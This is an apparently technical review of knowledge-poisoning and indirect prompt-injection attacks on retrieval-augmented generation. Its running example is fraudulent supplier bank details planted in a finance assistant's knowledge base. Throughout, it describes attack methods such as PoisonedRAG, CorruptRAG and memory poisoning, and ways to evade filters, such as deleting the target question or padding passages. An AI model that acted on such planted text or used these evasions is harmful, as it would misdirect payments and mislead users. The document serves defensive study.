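# Residual risk in layered defences against poisoning of retrieval-augmented generation

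## How a writable knowledge base exposes a RAG system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a store of documents, called the knowledge base, and gives them to a language model before it answers a question. Organisations like RAG because they can update the documents without retraining the model, and because an answer can point back to its source. However, anyone who can add or change text in the knowledge base also has some control over the answers. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants or alters a document to make the system give an answer or take an action of their choosing. Operators usually respond with several layers of checks, each of which catches some poisoned documents and misses others. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the checks.

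### One question, from document to answer

Suppose a company's finance staff use an assistant built this way. Its knowledge base holds the finance manual, supplier contracts, wiki pages and support tickets. An employee asks the assistant which bank account to use when paying a certain supplier.

Most of the work happens before anyone asks. Software splits each document into short passages, and an encoder (a neural network) turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the question arrives, an encoder embeds it too. The retriever then scores every passage d against the question q, as Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write it out in their survey of attacks and defences:

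score(q, d) = similarity(E(q), E(d))

Here E is the encoder, and the similarity is typically a cosine or a dot product. The k passages with the highest scores form the retrieved set; experiments often use k = 5. The system gives the model those passages, the question and the operator's standing instructions, and the model uses all three to write an answer.

The score depends on wording and subject, not on who wrote the passage, when, or whether it is true, so a paragraph from a signed contract and one from a stranger's support ticket compete equally for the same five places. An operator can add such information at other points. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path into six stages: the outside sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the model's input, generation, and delivery of the response with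 any later clean-up. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 act mainly by poisoning knowledge before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers work mainly at the corresponding point, on the integrity and origin of the knowledge base.

### The two conditions

For a planted document to misdirect a payment, the retriever must return it when someone asks about that supplier, and its presence must then move the model's answer to the attacker's account. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, introduced this pair as the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and later studies commonly use their attack as a baseline. Their attacker picks M target questions and a false answer for each, then adds N texts per question to the knowledge base. The attacker cannot read the knowledge base or query the model. The goal is to make this quantity as large as possible:

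(1/M) × the number of target questions Qᵢ for which the model, given the top k passages from the poisoned knowledge base, answers Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the false answer chosen for question Qᵢ. The retrieval condition follows directly, since a text outside the top k never reaches the model. For the generation condition Zou and colleagues test each text by itself, asking whether the model would give the false answer if that text were its only context. This is somewhat stricter than an attack needs (several texts might achieve together what none achieves alone), but it allows them to treat each text separately.

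The comparisons support treating retrieval and supplying the false answer as separate conditions for a successful attack. On Natural Questions, a question set with a Wikipedia knowledge base, the retriever returned texts that closely matched the question but supplied no answer in nearly every search, yet they produced the false answer on only 3% of questions. Texts that contained the false answer but were not tuned for retrieval succeeded on 69%, and the retriever returned about half of them. Texts built to meet both conditions succeeded on 97%. On HotpotQA, a second benchmark, the retriever returned the untuned texts almost every time, and they succeeded on every question. An ordinary passage on the right subject can evidently be retrieved without special crafting, which weakens any defence that looks for traces of crafting.

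In the USENIX Security version of their paper, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) report a main result of 90% attack success with five planted texts per question in a knowledge base of millions of texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the rates were 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, a collection of web documents. The three knowledge bases held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Size gave no protection, as success stayed above 90% when they split all of English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.

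People often repeat those numbers without the conditions behind them. Zou and colleagues tested 100 closed-ended questions per benchmark, each with one specific factual answer. The models, which included PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are several generations old. The system retrieved five passages (k = 5) and the attacker planted five, so the planted texts could fill the entire retrieved set. On Natural Questions, the poison fraction, which is the share of the retrieved set that is poisoned, averaged 96%. When the researchers raised k above five, legitimate passages took the extra places and the success rate fell.

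*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. That may take only one text. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) still measured success on 30% to 46% of questions, depending on the benchmark, using GPT-5.5 with a single plain PoisonedRAG text per question and five retrieved passages. The two findings are compatible because the other four passages may be about the right subject without containing the answer. In a company's knowledge base, a supplier's account number may appear only on one contract page and in one old email, so three poisoned texts would outnumber them.

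The payment question also differs from the benchmark questions in that it concerns a private fact, which probably favours the attacker. Benchmark questions concern public facts, many of which a model has learned in training, and Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that stronger models may resist poisoning partly by checking retrieved claims against what they learned. A supplier's bank details are unlikely to be in any training data, so the model would have nothing to check the planted number against. Attack success rates on public facts may therefore understate the danger for private ones.

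### False facts and instructions

A poisoned document can carry two kinds of payload. One is a false fact, such as a plausible notice of changed bank details that lists the attacker's account. The other is an instruction telling the model to give a certain answer, ignore other passages or use a tool. Researchers call the second kind indirect prompt injection because the command arrives through retrieved text rather than from the user. Tran and colleagues call the two kinds misleading evidence and instruction-bearing payload. They also describe documents that the retriever returns only when the question contains a trigger phrase. These can carry either payload, because the trigger only affects when they are retrieved.

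An injected command is easier to detect than a false fact because a command to an AI system is out of place in a contract or a price list. An operator can also try to train or prompt the model to treat retrieved text as data, not as instructions. This does not help against a false account number, which has the same form as a true one, because the attacker wants the model to treat it as data.

Whether injected instructions or false facts work better depends on the model. In tests by Zou and colleagues, injected instructions succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets and false facts on 97%, partly because the instruction texts were retrieved less often. Zhurekbay and colleagues found the reverse on GPT-5.2, where an instruction-style injection succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions across three benchmarks and a plain false statement on 40% to 66%. On the much smaller Mistral-7B, the false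 statement did better. A defender therefore has good reason to prepare for both.

### Who can write to a knowledge base

Write access here means any ability to add or change text that the knowledge base will store. Many people have it without realising.

Some of the people who can write to the knowledge base are complete outsiders. If it draws on Wikipedia, anyone who edits the right article can change what it contains; Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. If it draws on a web crawl, anyone who publishes a crawled page can add to it, and they can use search-engine optimisation to make their pages easier to find. Customers and suppliers can add to it wherever the system indexes their messages. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, Ray Canzanese of the security company Netskope lists emails,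 documents, web pages and support tickets among the external data that can make a business a target. For the payment assistant, the ticket queue is the obvious worry. Fraudsters already pose as suppliers and send companies new bank details. A clerk might doubt such a request, but an assistant that indexes tickets would treat it as reference material.

Employees write to wikis and shared folders as part of their jobs, so an insider can plant a document there with no technical skill. Someone with a stolen account can do whatever its owner could. Any control that relies on provenance (the record of who wrote a document, when, and by what route it arrived) handles stolen accounts poorly, because the record will show a trusted colleague as the author.

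Finally, the system itself can write to the knowledge base. Many assistants save notes between conversations and retrieve them later, which is why Xu and colleagues count such memory as part of the knowledge store. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names an official booking provider. The assistant saves the claim as a fact about the organisation and repeats it a month later, when a user's flight is cancelled. The page's author never had an account on the system, because the assistant wrote the entry. Unless the assistant also recorded the claim's source, nothing in its memory would lead back to the page.

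### What attackers have done so far

Nearly all the evidence above comes from researchers attacking systems they had set up themselves, and there is little evidence of real attacks. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, told IT Pro in 2026 that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from security researchers.

The best-documented case of real use is commercial. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a favourable entry in the memory of a user's AI assistant, typically that the company was a trusted source. Links and "Summarize with AI" buttons opened the assistant with the prompt already filled in. The companies were all real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and ready-made tools for doing this were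 freely available. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft gives no overall success rate. This route also differs from the payment example because each click affected only one user's assistant, whereas a poisoned document in a shared knowledge base can reach everyone who asks the relevant question.

In laboratory tests, a memory attack called MINJA, which plants records by sending an assistant ordinary queries, got its records stored more than 95% of the time and had an attack success rate above 70% on three models, according to TechRadar. A January 2026 paper cited in the same article warns that those results came from idealised conditions.

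Neither Microsoft nor IT Pro documents a theft carried out through a poisoned company knowledge base. That is somewhat reassuring, but such a theft could go unrecognised. Kasabji points out that this kind of attack may involve no malware, stolen credentials or compromised account, which are what conventional security tools look for. A misdirected payment might well be recorded as ordinary invoice fraud, without anyone asking where the clerk got the account number.

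### Terms for measuring a defence

Six terms recur wherever people test or report on these defences. The figures in the table are invented for the payment assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer, under stated test conditions | The attacker targets 50 supplier questions and the assistant gives the false account on 20: 40% |
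| Miss rate | The share of poisoned documents that a check lets through | A ticket filter passes 3 of 20 planted tickets: 15% |
| False-positive rate | The share of legitimate documents that a check wrongly blocks | The same filter blocks 40 of 2,000 genuine tickets: 2% |
| Operating point | The threshold at which the operator deploys a check, which fixes its miss rate and false-positive rate together | The filter blocks tickets that score above 0.8; a threshold of 0.6 would catch more planted tickets and block more genuine ones |
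| Adaptive attacker | An attacker who knows which defences are in place and changes the attack to suit | On learning that the filter covers only tickets, the attacker turns to the wiki |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the stated controls are in place | The filter is running and a clerk confirms large payments by phone, but a small payment can still go to a false account |

Published success rates are hard to compare, partly because researchers count differently. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the false answer appears anywhere in the response. When they checked GPT-4's responses on Natural Questions by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. *Architecture Matters* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the response must contain the false answer and fail to give the correct one, so a reply that mentions the false answer in order to reject it does not count. The denominator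 also varies. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates from 46.7% with GPT-5.3 to 93.3% with Llama 4, but only for attacks in which poisoned documents reach the model, so it excludes those that fail at retrieval. With only 15 scenarios, one success more or less changes those rates by almost seven percentage points.

A filter's miss rate depends on the attack it faces, so a figure quoted without the attack means little. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a filter that discards suspicious groups of retrieved passages. On MS MARCO, against the standard PoisonedRAG texts, it missed 5% of the retrieved poisoned documents and wrongly removed 10% of the legitimate ones. On the same benchmark, it missed 13% of the poisoned documents when the attacker had tuned the texts to the retriever. The filter's operating point is also a choice. Jiao and colleagues capped how loosely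 it may group passages so that it discards less legitimate evidence when no attack is under way.

Neither of those attacks was designed with that filter in mind. The attacker in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues likewise does not know which defence is running, and each of the five defences they tried still let some attacks through in some settings. An adaptive attacker can use the same attacks and may find better ones, so rates from such tests are best read as a lower bound on what a determined opponent could achieve. Even a sound success rate is only part of residual risk. If two companies ran the same assistant with the same rate, the one whose clerks phone the supplier on a number they already hold before changing its account details would lose far less money.

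## Screening documents for signs of poisoning

A screening filter scores each document and blocks those whose score crosses a threshold. This can work only if poisoned documents differ from legitimate ones in a way software can measure. Poisoned documents may, for example, be badly worded, arrive in near-identical batches, or repeat the question the attacker is targeting. The attacker decides whether a document has any of these features, so every filter depends on a guess about how attackers write.

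### At ingestion or at question time

An operator can screen a document once, before it enters the knowledge base, or at question time, whenever the retriever returns it. A filter at ingestion can measure how natural the wording is, search the knowledge base for copies, and compare the document's embedding with those of trusted documents. It cannot measure how closely the document follows a particular question, or how much it resembles the other passages retrieved with it, because nobody yet knows which questions will retrieve it. TriShieldRAG, a layered defence, includes an ingestion filter, but most published work is on question-time filters, as Kumar and Sahaym note in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), an October preprint that tests several of them side by side.

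False positives cause different problems at ingestion and at retrieval. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 documents bound for the payment assistant's knowledge base are poisoned. An ingestion filter with a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 1,000 legitimate documents to catch at most 10 poisoned ones, and someone has to review everything it blocks. Retrieval concentrates the poison, so the passages retrieved for a targeted question may include five poisoned and five clean ones. On every other question there is no poison to catch, and a retrieval filter can only remove useful evidence. Filtering at retrieval also delays every answer. On a desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured an average delay of half a second per question for a perplexity filter and 19 milliseconds for a clustering filter.

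### Odd wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the filter averages the negative logarithms:

f(R) = −(1/|R|) × Σ log p(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here R is the text, |R| its length in words and rᵢ its i-th word. Perplexity is strictly the exponential of this average, but both rank texts in the same order. A high value means unnatural wording. The filter is suited to detecting attacks that swap words until the retriever ranks a text highly, because the swapping can leave near-gibberish.

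PoisonedRAG gave it little to work with. In the version of the attack that needs no knowledge of the retriever, the attacker puts the target question in front of a passage that GPT-4 wrote, and both parts are fluent. When Zou and colleagues tested perplexity against their own attack, any threshold that caught most of the poisoned texts also blocked a large share of the clean ones. Texts tuned to the retriever were only slightly easier to catch. (The paper names OpenAI's cl100k_base as the model behind the scores. That is a tokeniser, which splits text into pieces and assigns no probabilities, so the exact method is unclear.)

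The results were even worse in a later test. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used whole-text perplexity as a baseline on Natural Questions, where it performed worse than random blocking, flagging 59% of the PoisonedRAG texts and 70% of the clean ones.

Attackers can also aim for fluency. The poisoned documents in Qian's *SilentRetrieval* (2026) had a perplexity of 32.4, against 28.4 for ordinary passages. About 5% of ordinary passages scored above 48.6, so a threshold low enough to stop a typical poisoned document would block far more than 5% of legitimate ones. A company's price lists and tables of account numbers would probably be among the first blocked, because they don't resemble natural prose.

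Perplexity filters catch some poisoned passages. On medical documents, Kumar and Sahaym's filter missed only 6% of the poisoned passages and blocked no clean ones, but they had generated the poisoned passages themselves from a template. The same kind of filter missed every poisoned passage released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions.

### Copies and outliers

Duplicate removal is meant to stop an attacker who floods the knowledge base with copies of the same text. The usual method computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only when two texts are identical, and deletes the repeats. Zou and colleagues tried this with the SHA-256 hash function, and the attack success rate did not change on any of their three benchmarks because GPT-4 had written each passage separately, so the wording always differed.

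A looser filter also removes passages with nearly identical embeddings. Kumar and Sahaym found that this version missed 68% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions, and 99% after they deleted the target question from the front of each passage. The five passages aimed at a question all open with that question, which is probably why some of them had looked like near-copies.

Directional Relative Shift (DRS) compares a document's embedding with those of known clean documents. It finds the directions in which the clean embeddings vary least and flags a document whose embedding lies unusually far from them along those directions, on the theory that poisoning shifts an embedding in ways that ordinary text does not. DRS does not need a user's query, so it can run at ingestion.

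In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, DRS missed 70% of the poisoned passages on the medical documents and 85% on Natural Questions. They had set its threshold to block 1% of clean documents, but it blocked 10% across four collections. DRS is also easy to miscalibrate. In an earlier draft of their study, they calibrated it on 199 clean documents, fewer than the embeddings' 384 dimensions, and it blocked 95% of the clean medical documents. With more calibration data, it blocked 3.5%.

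### Groups of similar passages

If an attacker plants five passages for one question, the passages tend to resemble each other. TrustRAG and RAGDefender both use this resemblance to filter retrieved passages when a user asks a question. TrustRAG's first stage groups the passages with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to its nearest cluster centre, and removes passages that are too alike in their embeddings and word sequences. The cut-offs are fixed and do not adjust to the operator's documents. RAGDefender first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, using cluster sizes and the distinctive terms that passages share. It then removes that many passages, choosing those that lie closest together.

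Legitimate passages can be alike too. Cheng and colleagues, who were promoting a rival filter, found that TrustRAG removed 55% of the clean passages on Natural Questions during a PoisonedRAG attack and 21% without an attack. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the same benchmark and found that it removed only 12%, but their own re-implementation removed 67% of the clean passages on financial documents. The payment assistant could have the same problem, since its contracts and invoices may all follow the same few templates.

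Clustering also works only when several poisoned passages resemble each other, so it misses a lone one. Tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues showed that one poisoned passage can be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Closeness to the question

A retriever favours passages that resemble the question, so attackers write passages that resemble it very closely. In an early defence, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five ways before retrieval, hoping that passages written for the original wording would drop out of the top five results. Attack success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Rewording a question doesn't change its subject, so the planted passages were still relevant.

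RAGuard, the filter that Cheng and colleagues built, combines closeness to the question with perplexity. (At least two other published projects share the name.) It begins by retrieving three times as many passages as the model will use, 15 instead of 5, to dilute the poison. Dilution helps only so far: Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, of which about 10% were poisoned, and their attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. RAGuard then splits each passage into two parts and applies three tests:

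- It subtracts the perplexity of the second part from that of the first, and flags the passage if the difference falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of the differences found in a sample of the knowledge base.
- It takes the higher of the two perplexities and flags the top 2.5%.
- It computes the similarity between the passage and the question and flags the top 2.5%.

Screening removes any passage that fails even one test. A clean passage can fail by falling in any of four tails of 2.5% each, so the expected false-positive rate is at most 10%.

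Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard missed 3.8% of the PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions and removed 2.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate stayed low when GPT-4 reworded the poisoned texts (4.8%) and when human annotators rewrote them (1.7%). Cheng and colleagues call these adaptive attacks, but the rewriters were trying to sound natural and did not tailor their texts to RAGuard's three tests. RAGuard caught more of the human rewrites than of the originals, which suggests that the rewriting left in place the features that RAGuard detects.

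Two details of the paper are hard to reconcile with its results. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the second test, the false-positive rate on Natural Questions was 40%. The filter blocks any passage that fails a test, so with both tests on it should have blocked at least 40% of clean passages. They also set the similarity threshold from 1,000 random texts. Nearly any passage that ranks in the top 15 out of millions will be closer to the question than 97.5% of random texts, so the rule, taken literally, would flag almost every retrieved passage. Kumar and Sahaym set their thresholds from clean retrieved passages, which makes more sense, and their version blocked 9.8% of clean passages on average.

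FilterRAG, by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from the observation that a PoisonedRAG text crams words from the question and the false answer into a short space. A small language model drafts an answer from each retrieved passage alone. The filter then computes a density:

density = occurrences in the passage of words close in meaning to the question or the draft answer ÷ distinct words in the passage

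It discards passages at or above a threshold. The results on MS MARCO with GPT-4 show how much depends on where the threshold sits.

| Density threshold | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

With no poison in the knowledge base, the system answered 85% of questions correctly. However, Edemacu and colleagues found the 0.2 threshold on a test in which every retrieved set held two poisoned and two clean passages and the model needed two, and they tried no attack other than PoisonedRAG. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the single threshold with a trained classifier and did slightly better (6% attack success, 85% correct), though its training examples imitated the same attack. In a company's files, the passage with the highest density may well be the right one. For example, a contract clause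 that gives a supplier's name and account number in a single line contains little besides the question and its answer.

### What the test poison gave away

Many of these filters had near-perfect results when first published. Kumar and Sahaym suspected that the poison in the tests was unusually easy to spot, because PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question verbatim at the start of every passage it plants. Of the 21 published evaluations of defences they surveyed, eight verifiably used poison containing the question, including those of TrustRAG and RAGDefender. (TrustRAG's paper describes poison without the question, but its released attack code adds it.) Another five used poison with a different giveaway, such as a fragment repeated several times or an unusual length. Two used poison built differently, without the question. For the other six, including RAGuard's, the published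 material was not enough to determine which kind of poison was used.

Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold they deployed. Without that rate, a low miss rate is weak evidence that a filter can tell poisoned documents from clean ones, because a filter that blocks every document also has a miss rate of zero.

Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the question at the front of each poisoned passage affected the filters' results. They ran the filters on the passages released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions, then deleted only the question from each passage and ran them again. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions, down from 99%, so the attacker loses little by leaving the question out.

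One of their measures, AUROC, is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every poisoned document scores as more suspicious than every clean one. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of poisoned documents caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

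Each cell in the table gives the result first with the question in the poisoned passages, then without it. The last row shows results for a single yes-or-no check of whether the passage contains the question, with ties broken by partial word overlap.

| Filter | Miss rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% → 100% | 0.5% → 0.5% | 0.773 → 0.729 |
| Near-duplicate removal | 67.8% → 98.9% | 0.5% → 0.9% | no score |
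| DRS | 85.4% → 93.0% | 15.4% → 16.4% | 0.539 → 0.450 |
| RAGuard | 19.1% → 76.3% | 6.5% → 6.1% | 0.953 → 0.758 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% → 7.0% | 14.9% → 15.3% | no score |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% → 17.2% | 2.5% → 11.7% | no score |
| Check for the question | 0% → 88.2% | 2.5% → 2.3% | 1.000 → 0.718 |

RAGuard's fall is the most striking. Two of its tests may have been responding to the question itself, because a passage that opens with the question is bound to be similar to it, and the question may also read quite differently from the rest of the passage. Changing the threshold would not solve the problem, since RAGuard would still miss 80% of the shortened passages at a false-positive rate of 5%. The yes-or-no check beat every serious filter in the table when the question was present, which shows how easy the original benchmark was.

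TrustRAG and RAGDefender did much better. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code for both, to rule out mistakes in their own versions. Given ten passages per question, five clean and five poisoned, TrustRAG's code removed 99.6% of the poison when the poisoned passages included the question and 98.0% when the question was deleted. On the top five passages, which is what the code normally receives, its removal rate fell from 99.0% to 85.0%. RAGDefender's fell from 88.4% to 83.0% on ten passages and from 71.4% to 59.6% on five. Both filters depend on the poisoned passages resembling each other, and the five poisoned passages are still similar after the question is deleted.

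High removal rates can hide cases where the model has no passages left to answer from. With the question in place, all of the top five passages were poisoned on 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages on 84. That is safe if the payment assistant then tells the clerk that it found nothing, but not if it guesses.

These measurements come from a small study. Each combination of document collection and attack had 40 evaluation questions, and the collections held 21,000 to 34,000 documents, compared with millions in PoisonedRAG's. In a larger collection, legitimate passages would probably displace more of the shortened ones. Kumar and Sahaym used one retriever and set some thresholds from 200 clean documents or fewer. They had the original code for only two defences and re-implemented seven, including RAGuard. Their version of RAGuard missed 19% of the poison even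 with the question included, five times the rate that Cheng and colleagues reported. The attack may explain part of the gap, since Cheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who tunes texts to the retriever, which tends to leave the awkward wording that RAGuard penalises. The drop between conditions is more reliable than either figure alone, because both conditions used the same code and questions.

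### A good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a deployed filter compares each score with a fixed number. Suppose a ticket filter scores genuine tickets between 0.01 and 0.03 and planted ones at about 0.97, and blocks anything above 0.5. If the attacker changes style and planted tickets score 0.10, they still rank above every genuine ticket, so AUROC remains a perfect 1, but the filter lets every planted ticket through.

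Kumar and Sahaym produced nearly this result with their own filter, a small neural network trained to recognise poison. On medical documents it initially had no misses and no false alarms. The poisoned passages were much shorter than the clean ones, so Kumar and Sahaym padded them with meaningless filler until the lengths matched. AUROC fell only to 0.953, but the miss rate at the deployed threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%. A threshold chosen afterwards to allow 5% false positives would have reduced the miss rate to 32%.

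The network had learned to treat short documents as poisoned, so it classed the longer ones as safe. A version trained without document length as an input missed 2.6% of the lengthened passages, and a different kind of model, trained on all the same inputs, missed none. The failure was therefore specific to one network and does not show that every trained filter is unreliable, but the AUROC alone would not have revealed it. The same lengthening raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage, in their re-implementation, from zero to 83%, so its good results on Natural Questions do not carry over to every attack.

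The remedy in principle is to move the threshold, but operators seldom have samples of the new poison to set it by. They do have clean documents, which are enough to set a false-positive rate. When Kumar and Sahaym reset their filter's threshold using clean scores, the miss rate on lengthened medical passages dropped from 98% to 75%, while the false-positive rate rose by 1.5 percentage points. This partial repair was possible only because the filter still tended to rank poisoned passages as more suspicious than clean ones. RAGuard had largely lost that ranking once the question was missing, and better calibration cannot restore it.

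### What screening buys

Screening stops careless and bulk attacks. Duplicate removal catches the same notice pasted into a hundred tickets, and a clustering filter may remove most of a set of five similar passages planted for one question. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question into every passage, where a simple text comparison finds it. These checks are worth having, particularly those that need little compute, because many attackers will use a published tool without changing it.

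Screening also makes a careful attack harder. Changes that get a passage past a filter can push it out of the top results, where it does no harm. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the medical poison and matched its length to the clean documents, the retriever returned only 18% of the poison, although their trained filter missed all of what was returned. An attacker who has to get poison past the filter and still have it retrieved needs more skill and more attempts, and each attempt gives someone a chance to notice.

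The extra effort needed to evade screening is not prohibitive. The strongest attack tested took genuine passages and changed only the relevant fact. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned 86% of these passages, and the trained filter missed 95% of those. An attacker who could repeatedly test texts against that filter got 98% of them through.

The main threat to the payment assistant is a single well-written ticket announcing new bank details for one supplier. The filters described here have almost nothing to measure in it, because it has no copies or close variants and reads like every other ticket from that supplier. There is also a theoretical limit to how much any other filter could improve on them.

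## When poisoned text looks like legitimate text

Better engineering might fix some of the failures described so far, such as those caused by a badly placed threshold or a filter that relied on patterns specific to one attack tool. But every filter works from a document's text and metadata, which do not show whether the document is true, and engineering cannot remove this limit. If a fraudulent notice of new bank details reads exactly like an honest one, a filter that checks only the notice has no basis for blocking one and passing the other.

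### The detection bound

The limit can be stated mathematically by treating legitimate documents, as the filter receives them, as draws from a probability distribution L, and poisoned documents as draws from a distribution P. Any set of documents, such as all tickets under 50 words, contains some share of the poisoned documents and some share of the legitimate ones. The total variation distance, TV(P, L), is the largest difference between those two shares across all possible sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if some set contains all of the poisoned documents and none of the legitimate ones.

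The documents that a filter blocks also form a set, S. Therefore:

detection rate − false-positive rate = P(S) − L(S)

P(S) − L(S) ≤ TV(P, L)

The first line only restates the two rates (the detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate). The second holds because TV is the largest difference in probability over all sets, including S. A filter that decides partly at random is a mixture of deterministic filters, so the bound covers it too. The result is standard in statistics, and *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) applies it to batches of documents uploaded to a RAG system.

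Suppose a filter for the payment assistant records only what form a notice of new bank details takes. The figures are invented.

| Form of the notice | Genuine notices | Fraudulent notices |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 70% | 50% |
| Formal letter | 20% | 20% |
| Message marked urgent | 10% | 30% |

Blocking the urgent messages stops 30% of the fraudulent notices and 10% of the genuine ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. Blocking the letters as well raises these figures to 50% and 30%, so the difference stays the same. No rule based on these three categories gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.2. If the fraudsters then copy the genuine mix of forms, the distance falls to zero. A filter that blocks 10% of the genuine notices will then block 10% of the fraudulent ones, as it would if it picked notices at random.

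The distance between poisoned and legitimate text depends on what the filter receives. Summarising a document, for instance as an embedding, can shrink this distance but never increase it, so a filter that receives the full text may detect poisoned text that a filter given only embeddings cannot.

A filter's false-positive rate also depends on which legitimate documents it is tested on. Few ordinary documents announce new bank details, so a filter could catch every fraudulent notice by blocking all such announcements. If genuine announcements made up 0.5% of legitimate documents, its false-positive rate would be only 0.5%. But the assistant would keep giving out the old account number of every supplier that had changed banks. Testing whether a filter meets the company's needs therefore requires comparing fraudulent notices with genuine ones.

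Getting around the bound requires evidence from outside the document. A clerk could check the new account number against a supplier register that ticket senders cannot edit, or phone the supplier on a number the company already holds. The inequality still applies, but to pairs of a notice and an independent answer. The distance between fraudulent and honest pairs is large because fraudulent notices usually conflict with the answer and honest ones usually agree with it. Confirming who wrote the notice has a similar effect, because an outsider cannot obtain the supplier's confirmation by writing a more convincing notice.

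### Why most alarms are false

Even a filter that separates the two distributions well will raise mostly false alarms when poison is rare. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100,000 documents taken in are poisoned. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would be strong by the standards of the previous section, and would require a distance of at least 0.89. It would catch 9 of the 10 poisoned documents but also flag about 1,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real.

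The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine legitimate documents flagged in the whole intake, for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. If the distance were only 0.2, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 21% of the poison, and about two of its roughly 1,000 alarms would be real.

Human review does not solve this by itself. At five minutes per alarm, 1,009 alarms take 84 hours, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged document has little more information than the filter had. Because the reviewer has to look something up anyway, it may take less work to skip the filter for the documents that matter most. If 500 of the 100,000 documents announce new bank details, including the 10 poisoned ones, phoning the supplier about all 500 takes about half as many checks as reviewing the filter's alarms, and it also covers the poisoned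 document the filter missed.

### Corrections and updates

Legitimate knowledge bases contain many documents that contradict older ones. Prices change, policies expire and suppliers change banks, and notices of these changes have to state that the earlier information no longer applies. Attackers can write poisoned documents in the same form as these notices.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one document per question, describing the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. One version uses a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the text as more natural prose. Across three benchmarks and four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. A single PoisonedRAG-style text, which needs no knowledge of the retriever, succeeded on 52%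 to 83%. Presenting the false answer as an update evidently helps, probably because it gives the model a reason to disregard the passages that disagree. Supplying more correct knowledge was much less effective against CorruptRAG than against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but cut that of CorruptRAG's template version only from 97% to 80%.

The same study also tested a language model as a detector. Against explicit injected instructions on Natural Questions, it caught 95% of the poison and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean text. Against CorruptRAG, it caught 10% of the poison and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean text, so it flagged clean text at twice the rate of poison. It is unclear why the false-positive rate differed so much between the two tests. This result does not prove that CorruptRAG's documents are indistinguishable from clean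 ones, because the bound limits the best possible filter and one filter's failure is little evidence about the others. In fact, CorruptRAG, like PoisonedRAG, puts the target question at the front of each document, which is an obvious giveaway.

A more recent attack, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), is designed to produce more natural documents. A language model writes a short account of how the accepted answer supposedly changed, inventing events to explain the change and endorsements from relevant institutions. Planting one document per question succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions targets, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. The retriever returned a planted document for only 66% of MS MARCO questions, which suggests that the model usually gave the attacker's answer when it received the document.

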